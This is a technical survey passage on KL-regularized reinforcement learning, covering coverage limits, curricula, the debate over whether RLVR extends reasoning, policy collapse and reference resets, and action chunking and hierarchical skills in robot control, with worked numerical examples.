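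Difficulty finding correct solutions did not limit learning either, since the model already solved 48.8% of sums of two eight-digit numbers before reinforcement learning. It solved none of 1,000 test sums of two nine-digit numbers, so the order of practice matters, because eight-digit sums provide successes from the start. Models that had seen more digits in pretraining began with higher accuracy on longer numbers, but their accuracy tended to level off during reinforcement learning. Their remaining errors were mostly miscopied or duplicated tokens, which have less in common with each other than errors at critical tokens do and may take longer to correct.

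The setting is also convenient, with a small model, a single task and a format that makes critical tokens easy to locate. The certainty weight helps little at steps where the reference is confidently wrong, and these steps add the most to a good plan's KL penalty. If the reference gives the right token a probability of 0.001 and one wrong token the rest, 91% of the penalty remains at m = 150.

### How coverage limits the search

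Coverage is how much probability the reference gives to good outputs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best regularized policy raises the probability of any output. In the two-step example, the coefficient is 35.5. If the best policy almost always follows a plan with joint reference probability q, the coefficient is about 1/q, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is about log(1/q). As q shrinks, the search needed to find the plan grows with 1/q, much faster than the KL penalty.

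Foster and colleagues prove that, on the hardest problems, an algorithm must draw at least roughly as many samples as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R/beta), where R is the maximum reward. For the six-step plan with a reward of 13.8 beta, both are on the order of a million. The bound applies to algorithms that learn about outputs only by sampling them and can check the reward of only a small fraction of all possible outputs.

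The proof uses a problem in which only one of many responses is good, and the algorithm doesn't know which. The algorithm can search blindly through the policy's parameters, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters, or it can sample from the reference policy until it draws the good response. This is a worst case, so an algorithm can do better on problems whose structure helps it find good responses.

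Better exploration can reduce the number of reward checks even when it cannot reduce the number of samples. SpannerSampling, an algorithm from the same paper, draws many outputs from the reference but checks rewards only for those whose features differ enough from outputs it has already scored. The number of reward checks then does not depend on coverage, although the number of samples still does. This is useful when the reward comes from a human judge or a slow experiment. Foster and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that changing the training objective alone cannot achieve the same efficiency for policies with fixed features. The algorithm must also filter samples from the reference.

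Coverage looks much better when measured one token at a time. The best policy in the two-step example raises the first step's probability by a factor of 4.1 and the second's by 8.6, so the token-level coefficient is 8.6, compared with a sequence-level coefficient of 35.5. For the six-step plan, the token-level coefficient is at most 10, while the sequence-level coefficient can reach a million. In general, for outputs of H tokens, the token-level coefficient can be 2 when the sequence-level coefficient is 2^H.

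An algorithm can take advantage of token-level coverage if it can return to unfinished outputs and try different continuations. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that does this, working backwards from the last token. The work it requires grows with the token-level coverage coefficient instead of the sequence-level one. The result also holds when each action is a longer piece, such as a lemma in a proof. It assumes that the best policy has the same simple form at every step as the policies the algorithm can learn. This in effect makes the soft value of an unfinished output a linear function of known features, so what the algorithm learns from one prefix applies to others. Such features may not be available when a plan shows no sign of success until the last step.

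A model can cover a target policy well even when the KL divergence between them is large. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define the coverage profile at a number N as the probability that an output drawn from the target is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from the model and keeps the best, to perform about as well as the target.

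The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. If, in 1% of cases, the target does something that the model gives a probability of e^−1000, the divergence is about 10 nats. One sample is still enough in the other 99% of cases if the model matches the target in them, even though 10 nats for a single plan would suggest about 22,000 samples (e^10).

Chen and colleagues tested this on a graph-reasoning task with sequences of different lengths. After training, the KL divergence between the data and the model grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile was about the same at every length. Length alone is therefore not an obstacle to finding good plans in training, just as it is not an obstacle to them at the optimum.

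### Curricula and checks on intermediate steps

Checking each part of a plan can make the numbers of attempts needed to find the parts add instead of multiply. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses problems that apply the same unknown rule T times, such as keeping a running total in modular arithmetic. The reference policy solves short blocks of B steps fairly often but almost never completes all T steps. If it solves each block with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p^(T/B).

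The algorithm samples attempts at the first block until a checker confirms the state at the end of it, then does the same for each later block, starting from the last confirmed state. With six blocks and a success rate of 0.1 for each, this takes an average of 60 attempts at single blocks, compared with a million attempts at the whole problem. For a 99% chance of solving the problem, the algorithm must allow up to 61 attempts per block, or 366 in total, compared with 4.6 million attempts at the whole problem.

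The confirmed states divide each long problem into short ones that the model can be trained on separately. Small errors still accumulate when the model chains its answers. For example, a model that is right on 90% of blocks gets six in a row right only 53% of the time. To reduce these errors, the algorithm trains several models, each concentrating on the blocks that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers by vote. The reference only needs to cover single blocks well, which can be an exponentially weaker requirement than covering whole sequences.

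This analysis has no KL penalty. The obstacle it identifies is sampling, and its remedy is a more informative reward. It also relies on the strict assumptions that the rule is deterministic, that the state at the end of a block contains everything later blocks need, and that the checker can test intermediate states. Tests for each function in a program might be able to test intermediate states, but a check of the final answer to a competition problem cannot. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues in more practical terms that if no attempt at a problem is correct, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce, so it needs outside structure before the reward becomes informative.

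### Does training go beyond the base model's reach?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards finds solutions that the base model could not. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

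Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test.

Training can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its coverage. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training makes the model solve the first problem every time and the second never, both figures become 50%.

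The regularized objective does not favour such a trade. For a reward of 1 or 0, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of success on every problem by e^(1/beta), so pass@k should rise for every k. With beta at zero, an optimal policy always answers every problem correctly. The narrowing must therefore come from sampling, updates or generalization during training.

Yue and colleagues' tests support this reading. During training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell even though the runs had no KL term. In a separate run, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Such a small coefficient barely changes the optimum, so the drop more likely came from the path of training or from chance. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, as did raising the trained model's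 temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. In both tests, the base model still scored higher at large k.

The paper also makes a weaker argument, based on perplexity. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that their tokens were easy to predict on average. But a few unlikely choices barely change this average. In a text of 1,000 tokens, six extra choices with probability 0.1 raise the perplexity by only 1.4%, yet they make the text a million times less likely.

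By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. A stronger model wrote the training text, so the student did not have to find the solutions itself. This result also suggests that sampling is the bottleneck.

Longer training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model almost never solved. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a base model with ProRL, a model trained for much longer with periodic resets of the reference model. On one set of graph-colouring problems with 15 vertices, the base model succeeded in 10% of single attempts and solved every problem within 512 attempts, so training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. With 20 vertices, the base model's success rate rounded to zero, while ProRL succeeded in 88.1% of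 single attempts. Skill gained on smaller graphs may have carried over to larger ones. On some other tasks in the paper, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many attempts.

Gains and losses can also occur in the same run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the gains did not show in the total. Updating the model only on problems where all eight sampled attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while updates on problems with higher success rates could reduce it. Since the all-failure groups had no success to reinforce, the improvement presumably came from making the failed attempts less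 likely, which leaves more probability for untried approaches.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that the two sides are describing different stages of training. Early training concentrates on solutions that already work and may narrow coverage, while prolonged training can expand it through exploration. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) emphasizes that training on finite samples can commit the model to a wrong approach when only some of its approaches are right. In its account, training without outside exploration mainly reweights what the model already samples. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated.

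Part of the disagreement is about what "beyond reach" means. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so whether a plan is within reach depends on the number of attempts. In 256 attempts, a reference model has a 92% chance of producing the two-step plan at least once and a 0.03% chance of producing the six-step plan. If training on easier problems makes each step common in turn, the six-step plan can become routine even if it never appeared in the base model's samples. Yue and colleagues compared models trained with the methods of early 2025, and their results do not rule this out.

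### How training can lose good answers

The answer with the highest reward can become less likely during training. Suppose a model gives the best answer, with a reward of 1, 20% of the time, a decent answer, with a reward of 0.9, 60% of the time, and one of many worthless answers the remaining 20%. REINFORCE changes an answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward of 0.74. Per unit of step size, the decent answer's score rises by 0.096 and the best answer's by only 0.052. The best answer's probability falls at first, even though the average reward rises.

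In this example the fall is small and temporary. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem where it is extreme. The base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but training drives that probability to an exponentially small value before it recovers. This happens with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor interference between problems causes it. Best-of-N sampling from the base model would find the best answer within a few attempts.

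A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and it averages only over answers the policy still gives. If the policy drops an answer that the base model gives one time in six and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence rises by only ln(6/5) = 0.18 nats, which is a penalty of 0.007 at a beta of 0.04. The k3 term in GRPO's loss reduces the reverse of this divergence, KL(base‖policy), which is more sensitive to dropped answers. Cutting the same answer to one in a million would add 1.85 nats to it.

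Huang and colleagues show that periodically replacing the reference with the current policy can avoid the collapse. If training solves each stage exactly, t stages with coefficient beta produce the same policy as one stage with coefficient beta/t. In the two-step example, the plan's probability is 35.5% after one stage, 96.8% after two and 99.9% after three. Each stage needs to change the policy only modestly, so the penalty can be strong enough to keep the policy where the gradient is informative. If training solves each stage accurately enough, then for most prompts the policy's probability of a best answer stays at least half the base model's throughout training.

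Resets protect plans that the reference can already find, but they do not remove the sampling needed for search. In the guarantees for the algorithms that Huang and colleagues analyse, the number of samples still grows in proportion to the average number of attempts the base model needs to produce a best answer, which is a million for the six-step plan. The full guarantees also assume that the policy is a simple function of fixed features.

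Practical reports also favour resets. Huang and colleagues cite a report from ProRL that a penalty towards a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss late in training and slow the policy's progress. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resets also beat the schedule of falling beta in training from human feedback, even though both methods have, in theory, the same optimum at every stage.

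### Training with beta at zero

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that the objective does not depend on the base model when beta is zero. No plan then needs a minimum reward, but the samples still come from a policy that started as the base model, so the first success of the six-step plan still takes about a million attempts.

A policy trained without a KL penalty often stays close to its starting point. Lambert shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model with no penalty. Over about a million attempts, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. According to Lambert, Shenfeld and colleagues attributed this closeness to sampling from the policy itself and found that using negative examples made no discernible difference.

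Removing the penalty therefore helps most with plans that training has already found. In the two-step example, eight attempts sampled from the reference policy include at least one success 7.7% of the time, whatever beta is. As successes accumulate, a policy trained without the penalty can learn to follow the plan every time, while the best policy under the original penalty follows it 35.5% of the time.

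## Do macro actions, chunks and skills make long plans easier to learn?

Larger units make a long plan easier to learn if the reference policy gives the plan more probability as a unit than as a series of separate steps. They can also make it easier to tell which actions earned a reward, and they can make exploration more purposeful. But a policy that commits to several actions at once cannot respond to what happens between them. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, whose policies often condition only on the current state. An ordinary language model already conditions each token on all earlier ones, so larger units do not raise a plan's probability under the reference policy.

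### References that span several steps

Suppose a demonstrator steers a robot around a pillar with two moves, left-left in half of the recordings and right-right in the other half. If the robot's sensor readings are the same after either first move, a reference policy fitted to single moves learns only that each move is left half of the time. It gives a probability of 0.25 to left-left and also to left-right, which runs into the pillar. A reference policy fitted to pairs of moves gives left-left 0.5 and left-right zero.

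A policy can copy the demonstrator exactly by remembering its own first move. This policy has zero KL divergence from the pair reference but ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the single-move reference, so a penalty based on the single-move reference discourages the recorded behaviour. For a habit of five identical moves, the divergence from the single-move reference would be 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77 nats.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded actions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) defines a single-step clone as one that models the next action given the current observation, and a chunked clone as one that models the joint distribution of the next k actions.

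The same difference can arise in the two-step example. Suppose demonstrators take each step 10% of the time, and the state does not show whether they took the first. A reference policy without memory gives the plan a probability of 0.01 regardless of how often demonstrators take both steps together, whereas one fitted to whole chunks learns that frequency.

| Reference | Plan's reference probability | KL cost (nats) | Best policy's probability of the plan |
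|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, no memory | 0.01 | 4.61 | 35.5% |
| Chunks, demonstrators always take both steps or neither | 0.1 | 2.30 | 85.8% |
| Chunks, demonstrators never take both steps | 0 | Infinite | 0% |

The first row is for a policy that remembers its first step and a reference that doesn't. If the policy also lacks memory, it chooses each step independently, as in the earlier section, and follows the plan only 3.8% of the time.

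Chunks can shorten the search for the same reason. A plan of three such pairs has six steps, and a reference without memory completes it once in a million attempts, while a reference that has learned the pairs completes it once in a thousand. Chunks therefore make long plans easier to find when the plans are made of familiar sequences. A chunk reference can be worse than a single-step reference when a plan joins familiar steps in a new way. If the demonstrators had never combined those steps, the chunk reference would never find the plan, while the single-step reference eventually would.

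A reference can have the same advantage without chunks if it conditions on earlier moves. After a left move, the single-move reference would then assign probability 1 to another left move. The probability of left-left would be 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as under the pair reference.

### Behaviour priors

Learned references for sequences predate the recent work on chunking. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) treat the reference as a distribution over whole trajectories, which they call a behaviour prior, and learn it alongside the policies for several related tasks. Unlike the policies, the prior is not given the task, so the best prior is an average of the task policies, weighted by how likely each task is given everything the agent has done so far. If one task requires going left around the pillar and another going right, a left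 move shifts the weight toward the first task's policy, and the prior then predicts a second left move.

Hiding some information from the prior is essential, because a prior that receives everything the policy does can copy it exactly, and the penalty then disappears. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to push a box to one target and walk to another. Either part earned 10 points, and completing both earned 50 more. Most policies learned only to walk to the target and never discovered the reward for the box. Learning was fastest with a prior that received the state of the ant's joints and the position of the box but not the targets. Movements sampled from this prior alone pushed the box around, so staying close to it kept the policy exploring the box part of the task.

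One such prior was given only the body state of a simulated humanoid that walked to a succession of targets. The policy's KL divergence from the prior was low while the humanoid walked, spiked whenever a new target appeared and it had to turn, and fell again once it had settled into the new direction. As with the decision points in a text, most of the divergence came from a few choices, because the prior had already learned the routine movements between them.

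### The KL divergence of a hierarchical policy

A hierarchical policy first chooses a skill and then chooses actions that carry it out. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, give both the policy and the reference this structure. The skill is a latent variable, meaning a number or vector that the policy uses internally and the environment never sees. Many skills can lead to the same action, so the probability of an action is a sum or integral over all of them, which is often too hard to compute. The paper therefore penalizes an upper bound:

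KL(actions) ≤ KL(skills) + expected KL(actions given the skill)

The first term on the right is the cost of choosing the skill, and the second is the cost of carrying it out. To see why the right side cannot be smaller, apply the chain rule to the pair of skill and action in both orders:

KL(skills) + expected KL(actions given the skill) = KL(actions) + expected KL(skills given the action)

The last term is never negative, so dropping it gives the inequality. It measures how much the policy and the reference differ in which skills they use to produce the same action. For example, suppose two skills make a robot close its hand in the same way. If the reference uses each skill half of the time and the policy always uses one of them, their behavior is identical, but the hierarchical penalty is 0.69 nats.

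This extra KL penalty need not change the best policy. If rewards depend only on actions, the best policy keeps the reference's mix of skills behind each action, as it does with wordings, and the extra penalty is then zero. The extra penalty can still matter before the policy reaches the optimum, or when the policy's form prevents it from keeping that mix.

A common shortcut is to let the policy and the reference share the same low-level controller. The second part of the penalty is then zero, so the penalty depends only on the choice of skill. But if the shared controller is also frozen, the policy can choose a skill but can't improve how the skill works. In the two-step example, suppose only one skill can lead to the plan, the plan's joint reference probability is still 0.01, and the reward is 4 beta.

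| Reference probability of the skill | Probability that the skill completes the plan | Best policy, frozen controller | Best policy, adjustable controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 6.6% | 35.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4% | 35.5% |

With a frozen controller, a skill is worth only its average reward. In the second row this is 2 beta, so the skill's weight is 0.02 × e² = 0.148, compared with 0.98 for everything else. The policy chooses the skill 13.1% of the time and succeeds in half of those cases. An adjustable controller can make the skill more reliable and so more valuable to choose. Freezing the controller therefore makes the policy less likely to choose plans that its skills carry out unreliably.

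Tirumala, Noh and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they moved the ant from reaching targets to crossing a corridor with a gap. The ant had to learn to jump, which the earlier task had not required. Letting the low-level policy diverge from its reference was critical.

When the old skills were enough, sharing them worked well. The ant first practiced moving a box to a single target, then had to move it to one of three. It performed better with a hierarchical reference than with a flat one without skills. The trained policy's divergence from its reference was 2.64 with the hierarchical reference and 11.35 with the flat one. The paper interprets this difference as a sign that the hierarchical reference models useful trajectories better, so the policy gives up less reward to stay near it. The flat reference was a Gaussian at each step, which cannot easily represent several distinct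 ways of moving, so its limited flexibility probably accounts for part of the gap.

The separation also allowed transfer between bodies. The researchers kept the high-level policy of an ant with 8 actuators and trained a new low-level policy for a four-legged robot with 12. The KL penalty on skills gave the new low-level policy feedback at every step, even though the task reward was rare. Reusing the high-level policy with this penalty worked better than training from scratch.

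Language models can use latent actions in the same way. A model might choose a code before each sentence, which a decoder then turns into tokens. If there are 64 codes and the reference policy gives them equal probability, always choosing the same code gives a KL divergence over codes of ln 64 ≈ 4.16 nats per sentence, however many tokens the sentence has. With a frozen decoder, reinforcement learning searches over 64 codes once per sentence instead of the whole vocabulary at every token.

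How much the codes reduce the KL penalty for a long plan depends on what text each code produces. If one code reliably produces the start of a good plan, the policy can choose that code and begin the plan with only a small penalty. If the plan is about equally improbable under every code, the policy cannot make it common without changing the decoder. A uniform reference over codes may also produce sentences at different frequencies than the pretrained model would. Using it then changes the reference distribution over texts, as does any uniform reference over an edited set of actions.

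### Chunks with and without a behaviour constraint

Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, tested chunks on sparse-reward tasks in which simulated robot arms stack cubes, solve button puzzles and handle objects in a small scene. Their method, Q-chunking, trains one network to imitate recorded behaviour in chunks of five actions. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each chunk will lead to. At each decision, the policy samples N chunks from the first network and carries out the one with the highest estimate.

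Choosing the best of N samples limits the KL divergence from the cloned policy to at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats per choice, which is 2.5 nats for N = 32. Over five actions, a policy that chooses each action separately can diverge by up to 12.5 nats, while one that chooses all five as a chunk can diverge by up to 2.5. With the same N, chunking therefore constrains the policy much more tightly per unit of time.

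The table gives average success rates on 25 tasks after a million steps of online training. The methods in the last two rows had first trained for a million steps on recorded data.

| Behaviour constraint | Single actions | Chunks of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 61% |
| Best of N samples from the clone | 63% | 86% |
| Penalty on the distance from the clone's actions | 58% | 86% |

Without a constraint, chunking made performance slightly worse overall and cut success on tasks with three cubes from 41% to 11%. With best-of-N selection, chunking raised success on those tasks from 23% to 64%. Chunking plausibly makes learning harder without a constraint because a chunk of five actions has five times as many numbers to set, and most combinations make no sense. The cloned policy limits the search to sequences that resemble the recordings.

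The constraint also needs a clone that can represent those sequences. Li, Zhou and Levine found that a Gaussian policy with a cloning loss often performed poorly. A Gaussian has a single peak, so one fitted to the demonstrator at the pillar would centre on driving straight ahead. Their successful versions used flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into samples from a complicated distribution and can keep left-left and right-right separate.

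Chunks also changed how the robots explored. In recordings from the first 1,000 steps of a three-cube task, the single-action policy often paused, particularly when lowering the hand to a cube. The chunked policy paused less and reached more varied positions. Its hand also moved further in each five-step interval throughout training. This fits the pillar example, where a policy that picks its direction independently at each step goes the same way ten times in a row only 0.2% of the time.

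### Working out which actions earned the reward

Critics usually learn by comparing their prediction at one step with the reward and their prediction at the next. Information about a reward then moves back one action per round of updates, and prediction errors can build up along the way. If 100 actions separate a decisive choice from its reward, the information takes 100 rounds to reach that choice, or 20 rounds with chunks of five actions.

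Summing rewards over several steps also speeds up learning for a critic that evaluates single actions, but the estimate then depends on the later actions in the recordings. If those actions were poor, the estimate for the action before them is too low. A critic that evaluates the whole chunk avoids this problem because the later actions are part of its input. In Li, Zhou and Levine's experiments, using multi-step rewards with a single-action critic lowered average success for best-of-N selection from 63% to 50%.

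*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied macro actions to training language models from human feedback. It grouped tokens into units, usually of fixed length, and used PPO to estimate values and compute updates for each unit. The model still wrote one token at a time, and a unit's probability was the product of its tokens' probabilities. The reference policy and the optimum for a given KL-penalized reward were therefore the same as in ordinary training.

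Training on forum summaries was about 1.7 to 2 times faster. A 2-billion-parameter model needed 1,700 updates with macro actions to reach the score that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. The final scores from the reward model, which have no fixed scale, were also higher:

| Model and task | Ordinary PPO | PPO with macro actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, summaries | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| 7B, summaries | 1.90 | 2.47 |
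| 2B, dialogue | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| 7B, dialogue | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| 2B, answers to questions | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| 7B, answers to questions | −0.61 | −0.56 |

Human judges preferred the macro-action summaries 74% of the time for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one. In dialogue, the figures were 52% and 56%, which are hard to distinguish from an even split because each comparison used only 50 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.5% of programming problems at the first attempt, up from 7.0%.

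Chai and colleagues attribute the faster learning to less noisy gradients, since grouping tokens leaves fewer decisions between an action and its reward. But according to Jang's derivation, grouping tokens does not change the basic REINFORCE update when the reward comes only at the end, so the gain must come from the parts of PPO that REINFORCE lacks. One is the value network, whose predictions probably also caused PPO's poor results in the comparison by Ahmadian and colleagues. Another is PPO's limit on how far an update may change an action's probability. If five tokens each become 5% more likely, none exceeds a limit of 20%, but the group exceeds it because it becomes 28% more likely.

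The best unit length depended on the task and the measure. Treating the whole summary as one action gave the highest reward-model score, while units of ten tokens did best in dialogue. Units of five tokens gave the best balance of relevance, coherence and consistency when GPT-4 rated the summaries. Units based on grammar or on the predictability of the next token also beat ordinary PPO. Large units did not make the model less able to react, because it still chose each token based on the previous ones and no environment responded in the middle of a summary.

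Chunks can also help a critic learn about the future. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) studied contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a critic learns to distinguish the state that actually followed from alternative states. Giving the critic three actions instead of one raised success by a relative average of 31.7% on recorded manipulation data. The relative gain was 93.1% in online navigation and movement tasks.

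With recorded data, grouping actions helped mainly when the recordings were noisy. On button puzzles, it raised average success from 9% to 34% with noisy demonstrations, but success stayed at about 28% with clean ones. It is easier to tell where a demonstrator was heading from three noisy actions together than from one.

To isolate the effect of better credit assignment, Korniak and colleagues used the chunked critic to train a second critic that took only one action as input, then used the second critic to train a single-action policy. This policy could not benefit from committing to a sequence, and it did no exploration because the data were fixed. It still outperformed the ordinary method by roughly 30% to 100% on three datasets for most of training. Better credit assignment therefore doesn't require the policy to act in chunks.

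### Acting before the environment answers

A chunk loses information whenever the right second action depends on how the environment responds to the first. Suppose that after the first step of the two-step example, a light turns red or green with equal probability. There is a red button and a green button, and each works only if it matches the light. The reference policy takes the first step with probability 0.1 and then presses each button with probability 0.1, whatever the light's color. The reward for pressing the matching button is 4 beta.

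A policy that chooses step by step observes the light before it presses a button, so it succeeds 35.5% of the time, as in the original example. A policy that commits to both actions at the start has to choose a button without knowing the colour. Each of its two useful chunks has a reference probability of 0.01 and succeeds half of the time, so each has an expected reward of 2 beta. Together they have a weight of 0.02 × e² = 0.148, compared with 0.98 for everything else, so the policy chooses one of them 13.1% of the time and succeeds 6.6% of the time. Even with a very large reward, its success rate could not exceed 50%, while the step-by-step policy's would approach 100%.

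Learning from recordings can hide this loss. A demonstrator who watches the light always presses the right button, so every recording of "first step, then red button" ends in success. A chunked critic trained on these recordings learns that the chunk is worth 4 beta, but a policy that carries it out without watching the light earns 2 beta on average.

Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, call data open-loop consistent if replaying the recorded actions without looking leads to nearly the same states as in the recordings. They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If the mismatch is at most ε for every recorded chunk, and the data include the chunks that an optimal policy would use, Q-learning with chunks falls short of the best step-by-step policy by at most

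3 × ε × H × H_c, where H = 1/(1 − γ) and H_c = 1/(1 − γ^h)

Here γ is the discount per step and h is the chunk length. The bound assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the same mismatch limit holds for recordings of the optimal policy. It does not depend on the average quality of the recorded behaviour. Chunking loses nothing when there is no mismatch, as in predictable environments.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the mismatch grows. With a discount factor of 0.99 and chunks of five, a 1% mismatch can reduce the return by up to 46% of the highest possible return under the paper's sharper bound. The paper constructs problems that come arbitrarily close to this bound, but they are worst cases, and the loss may be far smaller on a typical robot task.

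A small average mismatch between recorded and replayed outcomes does not guarantee that Q-learning will choose good chunks. Suppose a gate opens once in every hundred pushes, and a demonstrator walks forward only when it opens. The chunk "push, then walk" is rare in the recordings, so replaying the recorded chunks would usually produce the recorded outcomes. But every recording of that chunk ends in success, so Q-learning will give it a high value and select it. An agent that carries out the chunk without checking the gate will walk into a closed gate 99% of the time. Li, Park and Levine prove that such lucky chunks can make Q-learning choose very poor plans even when the data contains good ones.

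One remedy is to plan a whole chunk, carry out only its first action and then plan again. In the example with the light, the critic's overestimate then does no harm, because the policy takes the first step, sees the colour and picks the right button. Li, Park and Levine prove that replanning works well if two conditions hold. Outcomes must not vary much after the same first action within each source of recordings, or after the same chunk across all the data. The recordings with the light satisfy both conditions, since the demonstrator always succeeds. The gate violates the first, because the same push usually fails, and replanning cannot recover the wasted push.

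Their practical method trains one critic on long chunks, up to 25 actions in their tests, and a second on short chunks. The second critic estimates the best result a short chunk could reach if the policy completed it well. The policy then outputs only the short chunk or a single action. This keeps the faster credit assignment while letting the policy react sooner. The table shows success rates averaged over six difficult environments, where the longest task takes more than 3,000 steps.

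| What the critic judges | What the policy commits to | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One action, one step of reward | One action | 14.2% |
| One action, several steps of reward | One action | 68.0% |
| A chunk | The same chunk | 25.2% |
| A chunk | The first part of that chunk | 36.0% |
| A long chunk and its best completion | A short chunk or one action | 82.5% |

Most of the improvement over the first row came from using several steps of reward, which had hurt performance in the earlier Q-chunking experiments. The new tasks are longer and the datasets much larger, so moving information back quickly may matter more than the bias from poor recorded actions. Among the methods that used several steps of reward, the one that acted in full chunks did worst. The optimistic estimate is risky because it would also overvalue pushing the gate.

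Other methods allow adjustments during a chunk. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) samples several candidate chunks and uses a learned model of the environment to predict where each would lead. Its advantage over other ways of executing chunks grew with the amount of noise added to the robot's actions. It depends on the original policy generating candidates that include useful recovery options. *Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026) plans several actions at the start of each chunk and adds a corrector that can modify them at every step.

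Frequent replanning does not by itself make a policy good at recovering from errors. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to a cloned policy's action and measured whether the error grew or shrank when the robot either replayed the rest of the chunk or replanned. Neither reliably shrank the error, and replanning rarely turned a growing error into a clearly shrinking one. Goyal concludes that training should expose policies to deviations they must recover from. Replacing a single-step policy with chunks therefore loses less error correction in practice if that policy never learned to recover.

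### How long a chunk should be

Performance in control tasks tends to peak at moderate chunk lengths. On the three-cube tasks, Li, Zhou and Levine found that chunks of 10 actions gave the best final results. Chunks of 25 learned faster at first but had worse final results, and chunks of 50 never succeeded.

Besides slowing reactions, long chunks can keep a policy from using what its critic has learned, because the policy has to output the whole sequence. Korniak and colleagues trained policies with chunks of different lengths but let all of them replan after every action, so long chunks did not slow their reactions. Success on a single-cube task still peaked at about 72% with a length of 5 and fell to almost zero at 30. Yet the critic identified the correct future state more often at 30 than at 5. When they used the critics for chunks of 30 and 50 to train a policy that output only five actions,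 success recovered to about 50%.

The best chunk length also changes during a task. In *Adaptive Action Chunking via Multi-Chunk Q Value Estimation*, Shin, Chae and colleagues (2026) give the example of an ant in a maze. A long chunk keeps the ant moving in one direction on a straight stretch, but near a corner it may make the ant overshoot the turn. Their method generates ten actions and estimates the value of carrying out the first one, the first two and so on. It then samples a length, giving higher probability to lengths with higher estimates. All the options begin with the same action, so differences between the estimates reflect how many actions to commit to, not which action to take first.

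The next table gives success rates after online training. For each environment, the second column gives the highest success rate among four methods that choose single actions.

| Environment | Best single-action method | Fixed chunks | Adaptive chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a giant maze | 76% | 47% | 72% |
| Ant moving a ball | 74% | 67% | 84% |
| Humanoid in a maze | 92% | 32% | 82% |
| Three cubes | 24% | 57% | 67% |
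| Four cubes | 10% | 33% | 52% |
| Button puzzle | 64% | 38% | 90% |

Adaptive chunk lengths beat fixed ones in every environment, but single actions still did better in both mazes. Fixed chunks did worst with the humanoid, which depends more on constant feedback because it has to keep its balance. Chunks helped most with cubes, where a successful grasp requires a coherent series of movements. The adaptive method also used a different critic and allowed chunks longer than the usual five actions. But choosing lengths at random lowered performance in every environment where Shin and colleagues tested it, so at least part of the gain comes from matching the length to the situation. On the button puzzle, the average length grew during training as the policy learned to do in one chunk what had previously taken several.

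## How does an agent's tool interface change what it learns?

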